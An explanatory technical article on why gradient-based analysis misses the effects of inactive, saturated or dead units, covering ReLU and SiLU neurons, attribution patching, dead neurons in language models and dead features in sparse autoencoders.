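# Dead units and zero-gradient regions: what gradient-based analysis of neural networks misses

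## What gradients measure and how they become zero

A neural network is a function that computes its output through layers of units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up together with a constant, the bias. The sum is the unit's pre-activation, z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. A fixed function f, the activation function, then turns z into the unit's output, or activation, a = f(z). The best-known activation function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. This nonlinearity matters because a stack of purely linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer.

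The derivative of an output y with respect to some quantity in the network is a slope. It is the change in y divided by a small change in that quantity, in the limit as the small change approaches zero. A gradient is the list of these slopes for many quantities. Backpropagation computes them all in one pass from the output back to the input, using the chain rule of calculus to multiply slopes along the way.

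Gradients therefore take very little compute. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report in *AtP* that the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion separate neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and that testing each one directly would take a separate run of the model. A gradient estimate for all of them takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

Gradient-based analysis is any method that infers what matters in a model from derivatives of an output, a loss or an activation. Researchers use it to rank components, explain predictions, synthesise inputs that excite a neuron and search for inputs that cause failures. In all of these uses, a component with a zero gradient can still have an effect, because the gradient measures only the effect of an infinitesimal change.

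### Three derivatives of the same network

The word "gradient" leaves open what one is differentiating with respect to, and people routinely mix up three answers.

The derivative with respect to the inputs measures how the output responds to small changes in each pixel or word vector while the weights stay fixed. Attribution methods, which score how much each input or internal component contributed to an output, often start from this derivative. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) lists saliency maps among the first attribution methods for deep networks. A saliency map scores each pixel by the absolute value of the derivative. Adversarial search, which looks for small input changes that make a model fail, also uses an input derivative, usually that of the loss (a number that measures how wrong the output is).

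The derivative with respect to an activation treats a value inside the network as a variable. In activation patching, a researcher replaces a component's activation with its value on another input, reruns the model and measures the change in output. Attribution patching estimates this change for all components at once, as the activation difference times the gradient. In *Attribution Patching*, which introduced the technique, Nanda specifies that the input and parameters stay fixed while the activation varies, and admits that this is a "weird thing" to do with a gradient.

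Most gradients are computed for training, which needs the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights. The training algorithm moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

One unit is enough to show how the three relate. Write g for ∂y/∂a, the slope of the output with respect to the unit's activation, and f′(z) for the slope of the activation function at the current pre-activation. Then:

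- the unit's share of the derivative with respect to its input xᵢ is g · f′(z) · wᵢ
- the derivative with respect to its weight wᵢ is g · f′(z) · xᵢ
- the derivative with respect to its activation a is g

The factor f′(z) appears in the input and weight derivatives but not in the activation derivative. So if a unit is on a flat part of its activation function, where f′(z) is zero, no gradient passes back through it to the inputs and its weights get no update, but the estimate of its own effect on the output is unaffected.

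Take a network with a single neuron: z = 2x − 3, a = ReLU(z), y = 4a + x. At x = 1 the pre-activation is −1, so a = 0 and y = 1. The slope of y with respect to x is 4 · 0 · 2 + 1 = 1, where the final 1 comes from the direct path. Moving to x = 2 should therefore add about 1. In fact z becomes 1, a becomes 1, and y rises from 1 to 6, an increase of 5. Here are the same estimates for each place where one could cut into the network (in the last three rows x stays at 1):

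| What changes | Derivative at x = 1 | Estimated change in y | True change in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| input x, from 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| pre-activation z, from −1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| activation a, from 0 to 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| weight on x, from 2 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The gradient gives the inactive neuron's own effect exactly, but it underestimates the effect of everything upstream, including the neuron's pre-activation, which is only one arithmetic step earlier. Two analysts who both calculate the gradient correctly will therefore disagree completely about this neuron if one measures its effect before the ReLU and the other measures it after.

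The estimate for a is exact only because y is linear in a. In a deep network, more nonlinearities follow, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of attribution patching's error to them. The gradient can also overestimate a change. At x = 2 the neuron is active and the slope is 4 · 1 · 2 + 1 = 9, so the gradient predicts that stepping back to x = 1 will lower y by 9, but y actually falls by 5.

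Zero gradients do little harm to training. Maas, Hannun and Ng (2013), in *Rectifier Nonlinearities Improve Neural Network Acoustic Models*, worried that gradient descent would never adjust a unit that never activates, so they compared ReLU with a "leaky" version whose slope for negative z is 0.01 instead of 0. On speech recognition with four hidden layers, the word error rates were 23.6% and 23.7%. Training probably tolerates zero gradients because it sums derivatives over many examples, and a unit that is inactive on one is active on another. An explanation of a single prediction lacks this advantage because it uses the gradient from only one example.

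### Four causes of a zero gradient

The simplest case is a ReLU unit that is inactive on an input, meaning that its output there is zero. The slope of ReLU, f′(z), is 0 when z < 0 and 1 when z > 0. It is undefined at exactly 0, where software takes it to be 0 by a convention given in *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning. Many language models instead use smooth relatives of ReLU such as GELU, z · Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. GELU's slope is rarely exactly zero for negative z, but at z = −5 it is about −0.000007, which is effectively zero for ranking components.

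An inactive unit blocks only the paths that run through it. Inactive units make the whole gradient of a plain layered network zero only when every unit in some layer is inactive on the same input. Rister and Rubin (2020), in *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks*, calculate how often this happens before training, when the weights are random and symmetric around zero. Each unit is inactive on a given input with probability 1/2, so a layer of n units is wholly inactive with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the probability that each of k layers has at least one active unit is (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᵏ. With 8 units per layer and 100 layers, that is about 68%. With 64 units per layer, it is almost exactly 1. In networks of realistic width, inactive units therefore typically leave a gradient that looks normal but has terms missing, as in the example above, where the slope was 1, not 0. These missing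 terms are harder to notice than a row of zeros.

A function saturates where it flattens out, so that small changes to its input barely change its output. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and its slope is σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). The slope peaks at 0.25 when z = 0 and falls to roughly 0.000045 at z = ±10. Ignoring the weights, chaining sigmoids shrinks the gradient further, and ten in a row multiply it by at most 0.25¹⁰, which is less than a millionth.

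Softmax turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and its slopes also approach zero as it saturates. A share p has slope p(1 − p) with respect to its own score, so a share of 0.999 has a slope of about 0.001. Attention layers in language models use softmax to set how much each token draws from the others, and Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching misses important components when attention is saturated.

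ReLU networks can saturate as well. The standard illustration is F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). This function equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the pre-activation 1 − x is −1, so the ReLU is inactive and the slope of F is 0.

Cancellation needs no flat piece anywhere. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the derivative of an output with respect to an input as a sum over all the paths that connect them:

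∂y/∂x = Σ over paths p of (product of the weights on p) × (product of the slopes f′(z) on p)

An inactive or saturated unit makes individual terms zero or tiny, but large terms of opposite sign can also add up to zero. For example, G(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) equals F(x) for every x ≥ 0. At x = 2, however, both ReLUs in G are active, and their paths have slopes of +1 and −1, which add up to 0. Checking G for inactive units before trusting its gradient would not reveal this cancellation.

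If y = 3x − 3x, the paths from x cancel everywhere, so x has no effect and the zero gradient is correct. The zero is misleading when the paths cancel at the current point but not further away, as in G. Near-cancellation makes the estimated total sensitive to small errors. Suppose a component adds 10 to the output directly and subtracts 9 through later layers, for a net effect of 1. If the linear estimate of the indirect part is −9.9, an error of 10%, the estimated total is 0.1, which is too small by a factor of ten. Kramár and colleagues describe false negatives like this, where a component has a large true effect but a negligible score.

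The fourth cause is a step function, H(z), which is 0 for z < 0 and 1 for z > 0. Its slope is 0 everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. The artificial neurons of McCulloch and Pitts (1943) were thresholds of this kind, and when gradient-based training took over, the sigmoid became popular because it is a smooth approximation to a step. Steps still occur wherever a system rounds a number, picks the highest-scoring item from a list or selects a particular word. They are worse for gradients than ReLUs because they are flat on both sides of the threshold, whereas a ReLU slopes on one side, so a derivative taken at a different input may well reveal what it does. If y = H(x − 1), y rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but the average slope over all the points in between, excluding the jump itself, is 0.

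### One input, one dataset, every input

The claim that the gradient through a unit is zero can apply to a single input, a set of inputs, or every possible input. The neuron z = 2x − 3 from the earlier example is inactive at x = 1 and on any dataset in which x lies between 0 and 1.4, but it is active for any x above 1.5.

A dead unit is one that never fires on a large reference dataset. It is provably dead if no possible input can make it fire. (Some papers use "dead" for a unit that is merely off on the current input.) Rister and Rubin describe this geometrically. A neuron is inactive on the inputs where w · x + b ≤ 0, which form a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. The neuron is provably dead if this half-space contains every possible input. A half-space never covers the whole space, so a neuron with at least one nonzero weight cannot be provably dead if its inputs can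 take any value.

Real inputs have restricted ranges. Pixel values often run from 0 to 1, and ReLU outputs are never negative. If every input lies between 0 and 1, a unit's largest possible pre-activation is its bias plus the sum of its positive weights, and if that total is 0 or less, the unit is provably dead. The same calculation, with suitable ranges for each input, can prove that a unit in a deeper layer is dead. A positive total is inconclusive there, because the combination of inputs that would produce the maximum may never occur.

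It is normal for a ReLU unit to be inactive on a given input. Maas and colleagues measured how often each unit in the last hidden layer of their four-layer speech network fired over 10,000 held-out inputs, and the average was 11%. The rates were fairly even across units, with a standard deviation of 0.04, so the low average did not come from a few very active units and many dead ones. On a typical input, about nine in ten units had zero slope, but most of them were active on other inputs. The number of units that never fire at all varies a great deal between models.

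A dead unit, one with a negative pre-activation on all training examples, gets no gradient signal, but it may still recover if it is beyond the first layer. The layers below it keep changing because gradient reaches them through other units, and these changes may shift its inputs far enough to make it fire again. The university course text *Activation Functions and the Vanishing Gradient* states that a dead unit can never recover, which is right for a first-layer unit under plain gradient descent but too strong for deeper units.

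### Local slopes and finite effects

A baseline is the reference input or activation with which one compares the actual one, such as a black image. With a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 2, the output of the earlier function F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1, and only x could have caused the change. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so multiplying it by the distance from the baseline also gives 0. Plain gradients therefore violate a requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity: if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and the predictions differ, that feature must get a nonzero attribution.

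Using the slope at the baseline does not help much, because that slope is 1, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an effect of 2, double the true value. The average slope between the baseline and the input is 0.5, which gives the correct effect. Integrated gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues went on to propose, computes averages of this kind. The ReLU inside F follows the pattern of the first example. Its activation falls from 1 at the baseline to 0 at the input, and the derivative of F with respect to that activation is −1, so turning the unit off has an effect of −1 × −1 = 1, which is correct. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) observe more generally, in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, that a neuron can carry meaningful information in a region where its gradient is zero.

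A ReLU network consists of linear functions, each valid in its own region of the input space, and each has an intercept as well as slopes. Around x = 2, F is the linear function 0 · x + 1, so its gradient is zero and its entire output of 1 comes from the intercept. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no saliency map can both depend only on the local linear model and add up to the full change in output, because a linear model with D inputs has D + 1 parameters and a saliency map has only D numbers.

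An input's slope can differ from its contribution even when the function is linear. Ancona and colleagues give the example of capital that grows from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. By slope, the second investment matters almost ten times as much. But if someone puts 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 of the final capital and the second for 10,000. They call scores based on slope local attribution and scores based on contribution global attribution. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports the same difference in regression experiments with trained networks. For variables with a linear effect, the plain gradient gave a relevance close to 1 on every data point, regardless of how much the variable had contributed there.

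The gradient still correctly describes how F responds to small changes in x. At x = 2, the slope of 0 shows that a small measurement error in x would not change F. The mistake is to use that slope to predict what would happen if x were removed, replaced or changed by a large amount.

Let M(a) be the output as a function of some activation a, and let δ be the change in a being studied. The true effect is M(a + δ) − M(a), and the gradient estimate is the gradient of M times δ. Zhang and Wang write the difference between the two as a curvature term, ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives at a, plus a remainder. The curvature term often captures most of the error for smooth activation functions, but it captures none of it for ReLU. In the first example, the second derivative is 0 at x = 1, as it is everywhere except at the kink, so the whole error of 4 is in the remainder. Zhang and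 Wang's error bounds assume a smooth path from a to a + δ, so they don't hold when the path crosses a ReLU kink. Higher derivatives at x = 1 wouldn't reveal that the neuron switches on at 1.5 either, so finding the switch requires looking beyond that point.

The size of a finite effect also depends on the reference point, or baseline, it is measured from. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that attributions are meaningful only under a stated set of assumptions, including the reference point, and list zeros, the population mean and a random training example as common choices. With a baseline of 1.5 instead of 0, the difference in F is F(2) − F(1.5) = 0, and the zero gradient is correct.

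Making a large change to one input can also give the wrong answer. Shrikumar and colleagues use a two-input version of F, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), at the point where both inputs are 1. The gradient is zero for both inputs. Setting either input to 0 leaves y at 1, because the other input is enough to keep the ReLU's output at 0. y drops to 0 only when both inputs are set to 0.

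## Neurons that never fire in trained networks

When a unit is inactive on one input, an analyst can learn what it does by taking gradients at another input where it fires. A dead unit fires on no input in the reference dataset, so the input gradients there are the same as if the unit had been deleted. This matters only if some rare input outside the dataset can make the unit fire, because the gradients then miss its effect on that input.

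### How a unit dies

A unit with one input x between 0 and 1 and pre-activation z = 0.5x + 0.1 is active on every input. If one training step with a large gradient moves the weight to 0.2 and the bias to −0.4, z lies between −0.4 and −0.2 on every example. Both parameters then have zero gradient, so plain gradient descent leaves them unchanged. Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks parameters a little at each step, doesn't help if it shrinks the weight and bias by the same percentage, because z moves toward zero but stays negative. The unit can then become active again only if its inputs change, which requires trainable layers below it.

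Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, compare the buildup of dead units to the imagined gatekeeper in physics that traps molecules on one side of a wall. Gradients from small random batches of data randomly shift the weights of an active unit, but this stops once the unit is inactive, so units collect on the inactive side. To test this, they trained small networks on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Training on only the noisy part of the gradient killed about as many units as ordinary training did. Gaussian noise, which also moves the weights of inactive units, killed far fewer. In a larger image classifier, the number of dead units rose suddenly early in training, and few of them recovered. Higher learning rates and stronger regularization (penalties on large weights) increased the number of dead units.

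How easily a unit dies also depends on where its inputs lie. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) studies agents that learn Atari games through an image encoder whose random weights never change. The first trained layer has 64 units, each with 3,136 inputs. Norton defines the offset of those inputs as the distance from zero to their average, divided by their spread (the square root of their total variance). When the offset is large, the inputs form a tight cluster far from zero. A random unit's boundary between active and inactive inputs then usually misses the cluster, so the unit is either on for every input or off for every input. Simon, Adams and Zou had already worked this out for sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few features.

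A Pong screen is mostly an unchanging bright background, and its encoded version has a median offset of 27.5, compared with 0.9 for the GPT-2 activations that Norton also tested. Subtracting the average screen raised the number of live units in Pong from 3–6 to 59–63. The subtraction also changed the overall size of the inputs, so Norton could not attribute the whole increase to the offset.

Norton's second factor is the size of a training step, though the evidence for it is weaker. Adam, a widely used optimizer, changes each weight by at most about the learning rate per step. With 3,136 inputs of size 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, a single step could move a unit's pre-activation by about 3 if all the changes push it in the same direction. That is enough to move many units across the boundary at once.

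### Networks that are dead before training

Random initial weights can leave units dead before training begins. *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* (2018) examines the extreme case, in which a deep ReLU network produces the same output for every input. When this happened in its experiments, the gradient was very likely to be zero for every parameter outside the last layer.

Rister and Rubin bound the probability P that a network with n units per layer and k layers avoids this, meaning that at least one input gets through:

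(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᵏ ≤ P ≤ (1 − 2^(−n² − n))^(k − 1)

The lower bound is the probability that a single input gets through the network, which was given earlier. The upper bound uses the fact that every layer after the first receives only non-negative numbers. If none of the n² weights and n biases in one of these layers is positive, no input can make any of its neurons fire. With symmetric random parameters, this happens with probability 2^(−n² − n).

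With 2 units per layer and 100 layers, the upper bound on the chance of survival is about 21%, so most such networks start out dead. By the lower bound, 14 units per layer are enough for a 99% chance of survival with 100 layers, and 17 are enough with 1,000. Language models have thousands of neurons per layer, and their residual connections carry the signal around a dead layer by adding the layer's input to its output. Individual units in a wide network can still start dead or die later.

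### Counts in ReLU language models

In transformers, the standard architecture for language models, researchers usually count the hidden units of each layer's feed-forward block as neurons. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, counted dead neurons in OPT, a family of ReLU models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran over 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, mathematics, code, Reddit posts, legal texts and medical abstracts through the models, and called a neuron dead if its output was zero on every token.

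In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of neurons were dead. All the dead neurons were in the first half of the network. Larger models generally had more dead neurons.

Voita and colleagues suggest that these neurons may be unable to fire, or may respond to patterns so rare that 20 million tokens contain none. The behavior of live neurons makes the second explanation plausible for at least some of them. Live neurons fired most rarely in the layers with the most dead neurons. The largest model had 5,351 neurons that detect specific tokens, typically the variants of one word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles". If that word were missing from the dataset, its detector would look the same as a neuron that cannot fire. Other neurons fired only at the first few positions of a text, and these would look dead in any dataset that left those positions out.

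Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, tracked which neurons fired on at least one token in a batch of 8,192 as they trained a model with six layers of 32,768 neurons each. In the first layer, the share of neurons that fired fell from 97% at the start of training to 13% at the end. In the last layer, it rose from 87.5% to 95.6%, because many neurons that were silent at first began firing later.

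At step 50,000 of 1 million, they took the neurons that had not fired in the current batch, about 30%, and forced them to zero for the rest of training. Accuracy was not statistically different from a normal run, whereas silencing a random 30% made performance collapse. So these neurons had no large average effect from that point on. The test is less informative about rare effects, because a neuron that fires on one token in 100,000 is silent in 92% of batches of this size, and removing it would barely change average accuracy.

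Wild and Anderson also dispute the usual view that neurons die by accident when an unusual batch switches them off. Few neurons switched off in the first 8,000 steps, when the learning rate was highest, but many did soon afterwards, which suggests to them that the model was converging on a smaller set of features. Chance may still play a part, since 77% of neurons remained in use at a third of the usual learning rate, compared with 70% at the usual rate. The final count also doesn't show how many neurons a model needs. When they trained a new model with each layer cut to the number of neurons still in use in the first, it performed substantially worse and again left a similar share of its neurons unused.

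### Smooth and gated units

Most current language models have replaced ReLU. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most common gated design and lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among its users. A SwiGLU neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, a gate g and a value u, and multiplies them:

a = SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(z) = z · σ(z)

The slope of a is SiLU(g) with respect to u, and u · SiLU′(g) with respect to g. A strongly negative gate makes both small, but not quite zero. At g = −5, SiLU is −0.033 and its slope is −0.027, which is thousands of times the slope of GELU at the same point. By g = −10, SiLU and its slope are both smaller than 0.0005 in size. Gating also adds a new source of zeros, because when u is 0, the output and its slope with respect to g are both 0, however open the gate is.

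Exact zeros almost disappear when a model uses SiLU instead of ReLU. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) trained a gated model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 neurons per layer in both versions. On an average token, all 5,632 neurons were nonzero with SiLU, compared with 911 with ReLU. Most SiLU neurons are still off under a looser definition. *Revealing the Parallel Multilingual Learning within Large Language Models* (Mu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) counted a neuron as activated if its activation function gave a positive output, and found that about 27% were activated per token in Qwen-14B. This count treats negative outputs as zeros, although SiLU outputs can be as low as −0.28.

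"Dead" therefore needs a threshold, and researchers have chosen very different ones. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, count a neuron as dead if its activation function's output stays between −0.1 and 0.1 (or at exactly 0 for ReLU) across five datasets of questions, comments and film reviews. They examined the first, middle and last layers. Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, require a neuron's typical activation to be under 5% of the layer's median and its gradient-based score, described later, to be under 1% of the average for both the gate and the value weights. Cetin and colleagues call a neuron dead if it never fires during one training step of about a million tokens.

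| Model | Activation | Neurons counted | Share dead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | first layer | 23% | Singh and Sajjad |
| Phi-2 | GELU | first layer | 21.5% | Singh and Sajjad |
| Llama-2-7B | gated SiLU | first layer | 0.05% | Singh and Sajjad |
| Mistral-7B | gated SiLU | first layer | 0.02% | Singh and Sajjad |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B and 7B) | gated SiLU | first layer | 0% | Singh and Sajjad |
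| Rnj-1 (8.3B) | gated GELU | all layers | 1.1% | Dewulf and colleagues |
| Laguna-XS.2 (33.4B) | gated | first layer | 28.6% | Dewulf and colleagues |
| 1.5B model with a penalty on activations | gated ReLU | all layers | over 30% | Cetin and colleagues |

Phi-2 shows that a smooth activation function does not by itself keep neurons alive. The tiny shares of dead neurons in Llama, Mistral and Qwen partly reflect the threshold. Apart from a narrow band of inputs around zero, GELU's output is within 0.1 of zero whenever z is below about −1.5, but SiLU's is that close only when z is below about −3.5. The same threshold therefore makes it much harder for a SiLU neuron to count as dead. The threshold also applies to the gate output before it is multiplied by u, so a neuron with a gate output of 0.1 could count as dead and still contribute 2 to the next step if u were 20.

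Dewulf and colleagues attribute the dead neurons in both models they examined to Muon, the optimizer used to train them. Muon adjusts the update to a whole weight matrix at once, and their leverage score measures the share of that update that goes to one neuron's weights. If a neuron's gradients stay small, Muon keeps its updates small too, and the neuron falls further behind. In their experiments, a variant of Muon that gives every neuron an update of equal size eliminated dead neurons. Neurons can die this way even if the activation function has no exactly flat region.

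In Rnj-1, the dead neurons were concentrated in early layers, as in OPT, and made up less than 0.1% of each layer beyond the tenth. About 99.8% of them were dead on all four test datasets, which included web text, code and mathematics, so they were not specialists in one of these. A purely gradient-based test would also have counted some neurons in later layers as dead because they had low leverage, even though their activations were large. Dewulf and colleagues call these results preliminary, partly because it is hard to tell from a finished model whether a neuron with small gradients is dead or has settled on a stable feature.

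### Dormant units and the loss of the ability to learn

Networks trained on changing data can gradually lose plasticity, the ability to learn from new data. *SingularClip* (2026) lists dormant neurons, which almost no input activates, as one of several mechanisms behind this loss. The weights of these neurons stagnate, which reduces the network's capacity to learn. Remedies include resetting inactive units and normalizing the values that enter the activation function.

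Language models lose plasticity too. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained GELU models with 5 to 314 million parameters (not counting word vectors) on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each full cycle, they measured how efficiently a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. Every model eventually learned it less efficiently, the smallest after the first cycle and the 83-million-parameter model only after the seventh. They tracked dormant units, weight growth and collapsed attention heads, but found no conclusive sign that would let them diagnose and prevent the loss.

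The number of live units is a poor guide to how well a network has learned. Norton's earlier Pong agents reached expert play with only 3 to 8 of 64 units live, although they took far longer to train than agents with a trained encoder. In Breakout, dividing the first trained layer's learning rate by 49 kept more units alive but lowered the scores, though the smaller learning rate may itself have slowed learning. Cetin and colleagues revived nearly all the dead neurons in their penalized model by mixing fresh random values into their gate weights after every step, but mean accuracy on seven tasks rose only from 46.2% to 46.6%.

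A count of dead neurons applies to only one version of a model, since further training can revive some of them.

### How much silence proves

Suppose a neuron fires on each token independently with probability p. The probability that it never fires in n tokens is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because −ln 0.05 is about 3. So if a neuron has not fired in n tokens, the 95% upper bound on its firing rate is about 3/n.

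Under the bound, a neuron that never fires in n = 10 million tokens could still fire up to 300,000 times in a trillion tokens. The limit is 150,000 times for the 20 million tokens used by Voita and colleagues, and about 366 million for the single batches used by Wild and Anderson.

These figures are optimistic. Tokens from one document are not independent, and a neuron that responds to a topic may fire many times in one text and never in thousands of others. If 20 million tokens came from 20,000 documents, the safer n would be 20,000, and the neuron might respond to as many as one document in 6,700. The bound also applies to only one neuron at a time. For it to hold with 95% confidence for all m silent neurons together, the 3 becomes ln(20m), which is about 13 for a layer with 25,000 silent neurons. The bound also covers only text similar to the sample, so a neuron that detects Thai could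 never fire on any amount of English.

One input that makes the neuron fire proves that it is alive, although synthesising such an input by following gradients is difficult when the search starts in a flat region. Proving a neuron dead takes an upper bound on its pre-activation, like the earlier one for inputs between 0 and 1. In most transformers, a normalization step rescales the vector entering the feed-forward block to a length of about √d, where d is its number of entries. If v is the neuron's weight vector, with the normalization's own scale factors multiplied in, and b is its bias, then

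z ≤ √d · ‖v‖ + b

For d = 4,096 and a weight vector v of length 1, the bound proves a neuron dead only if its bias is −64 or lower. Many recent models have no biases, so for them the bound is always positive, because it includes the case where the input points exactly in the direction of v, even if no text produces such an input.

The first layer, where so many of the silent neurons are, permits a tighter calculation. There, the vector before normalization is the current token's embedding e(t) plus a contribution from each attention head h, and that contribution is a weighted average of fixed vectors r(h, s), one for each token s in the vocabulary. Assume that the model has no biases, that positions affect only the attention weights, and that normalization only divides by a positive number. Then z has the same sign as v · (the sum of these vectors), which can be at most

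max over t of v · e(t) + Σ over heads h of (max over s of v · r(h, s))

If this number is 0 or less, no text can make a ReLU neuron fire, but a positive number is again inconclusive. For a SiLU neuron, a proof would have to show that the gate always stays far below zero, not just below it, and combine this with a bound on u to limit the neuron's output. At a gate of −10 or lower, for instance, the output cannot exceed about 0.0005 times the largest possible size of u.

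## Dead features in sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers instead study features, which are directions in a model's activation space that each stand for one concept. Because these directions can overlap, a model can represent more concepts than its activation space has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to recover them. It has a dictionary of features, usually several times more than the number of dimensions, and reconstructs each activation vector as a sum of a few of them.

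SAE features die for much the same reason as neurons do, but a dead feature is part of the tool for studying the model, so deleting it would not change the model itself. Dead features do harm by reducing the number of concepts the dictionary can represent. If 70% of a dictionary's 32,000 features are dead, it can represent at most 9,600 concepts. The model may use many more, but they will be missing from every analysis that starts from this dictionary. These missing concepts end up in the reconstruction error, which has no labels, or blur the meaning of the surviving features.

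### How an SAE selects features

Let x be an activation vector. An SAE with n features computes

p = W(x − b) + c

z = S(p)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + … + zₙdₙ + b

Here p contains the features' pre-activations, z contains their activations, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Each feature i has its own encoder weights wᵢ (a row of W), bias cᵢ and direction dᵢ. All features share the bias b.

The function S determines which features stay active. In a ReLU SAE, it keeps every positive pre-activation, and a penalty on the sum of the activations pushes most activations to zero during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but the derivative of that penalty is zero almost everywhere. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest pre-activations, provided they are positive. A JumpReLU SAE keeps those above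 a threshold learned for each feature, and training it requires an artificial slope at the threshold.

Training minimises the squared length of the error r = x − x̂. On one input, the derivatives of this loss for feature i are:

- with respect to its activation zᵢ: −2(dᵢ · r)
- with respect to its encoder weights wᵢ: −2(dᵢ · r) · sᵢ · (x − b), where sᵢ is 1 if S keeps the feature and 0 if not
- with respect to its direction dᵢ: −2zᵢr

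If S drops the feature, sᵢ and zᵢ are both 0, so neither its weights nor its direction get a gradient, even if dᵢ is the direction that would correct the error. Suppose k is 1 and three features have pre-activations of 3, 2 and −1. Their activations are 3, 0 and 0. The feature at 2 is positive but not the largest, and the feature at −1 is negative, but both get a gradient of zero.

As with neurons, this does no harm on a single input, but a dead feature has no other inputs to learn from. Its inputs also don't shift during training, as those of a neuron deep in a network sometimes do when the layers below it change, because the model that supplies the activations has finished training. Only changes to the shared bias b and the other features can still affect whether it activates.

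### Why many features start out dead

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with the same settings on models of language, images, proteins and genomes. Almost no features were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of molecules. Within the protein model ESM3, the share of dead features ranged from under 20% in some later layers to over 80% in early ones. They managed to train SAEs without dead features on every language model they tried, so the highest shares come from biology and vision models.

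In the worst-affected layers, most features were dead before the first training step, although unusual activations had been expected to disrupt training gradually. A few dimensions in these layers have large and nearly constant values on every input. If one dimension is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, a feature with a weight of +0.01 on that dimension gets a constant +10 and fires on every input. A feature with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never fires.

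In general, write μ for the average activation vector. At the start of training the biases are zero, so a feature's pre-activation splits into two parts:

pᵢ = wᵢ · μ + wᵢ · (x − μ)

The shift wᵢ · μ is the same for every input, and only the signal wᵢ · (x − μ) varies with the input. Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem as γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ lists the standard deviations of the dimensions. This is the same ratio as the offset in Norton's Atari agents.

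If a feature's signal is normally distributed, the feature fires far less often as its shift becomes more negative. At a shift of −4 standard deviations, it fires only when the signal exceeds +4, which happens on about 3 inputs in 100,000. At −5 it fires on about 3 in 10 million, and at −6 on about 1 in a billion. A typical training run in these experiments used 410 million tokens. If nothing else changed, a ReLU feature at −4 would get a gradient about 13,000 times during that run, one at −5 about 120 times, and one at −6 probably never.

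Simon and colleagues count a feature as dead if it never fires on 100,000 test inputs. They draw the line at the shift where they would expect exactly one firing, which is C = 4.26 standard deviations below zero. The initial weights are random directions, so with m dimensions the shifts of different features are roughly normal with standard deviation ‖μ‖/√m, and a typical feature's signal has standard deviation ‖σ‖/√m. The number of dimensions cancels, and the expected share of features that never rise above zero is

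P(dead by ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

TopK raises the bar, because a feature must also be among the k largest at least once. When γ is high, nearly the same k features win on every input, so the bar is roughly the shift that only k of the n features exceed. This gives

P(dead by TopK) ≈ Φ(t − C/γ), where t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)

For k = 64 and n = 8,192, t is about 2.42, and the formulas predict:

| γ | Never above zero | Never among the top 64 |
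|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| approaching infinity | 50% | 99.2% |

AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15, and about 98% of its SAE's features were indeed dead at the start.

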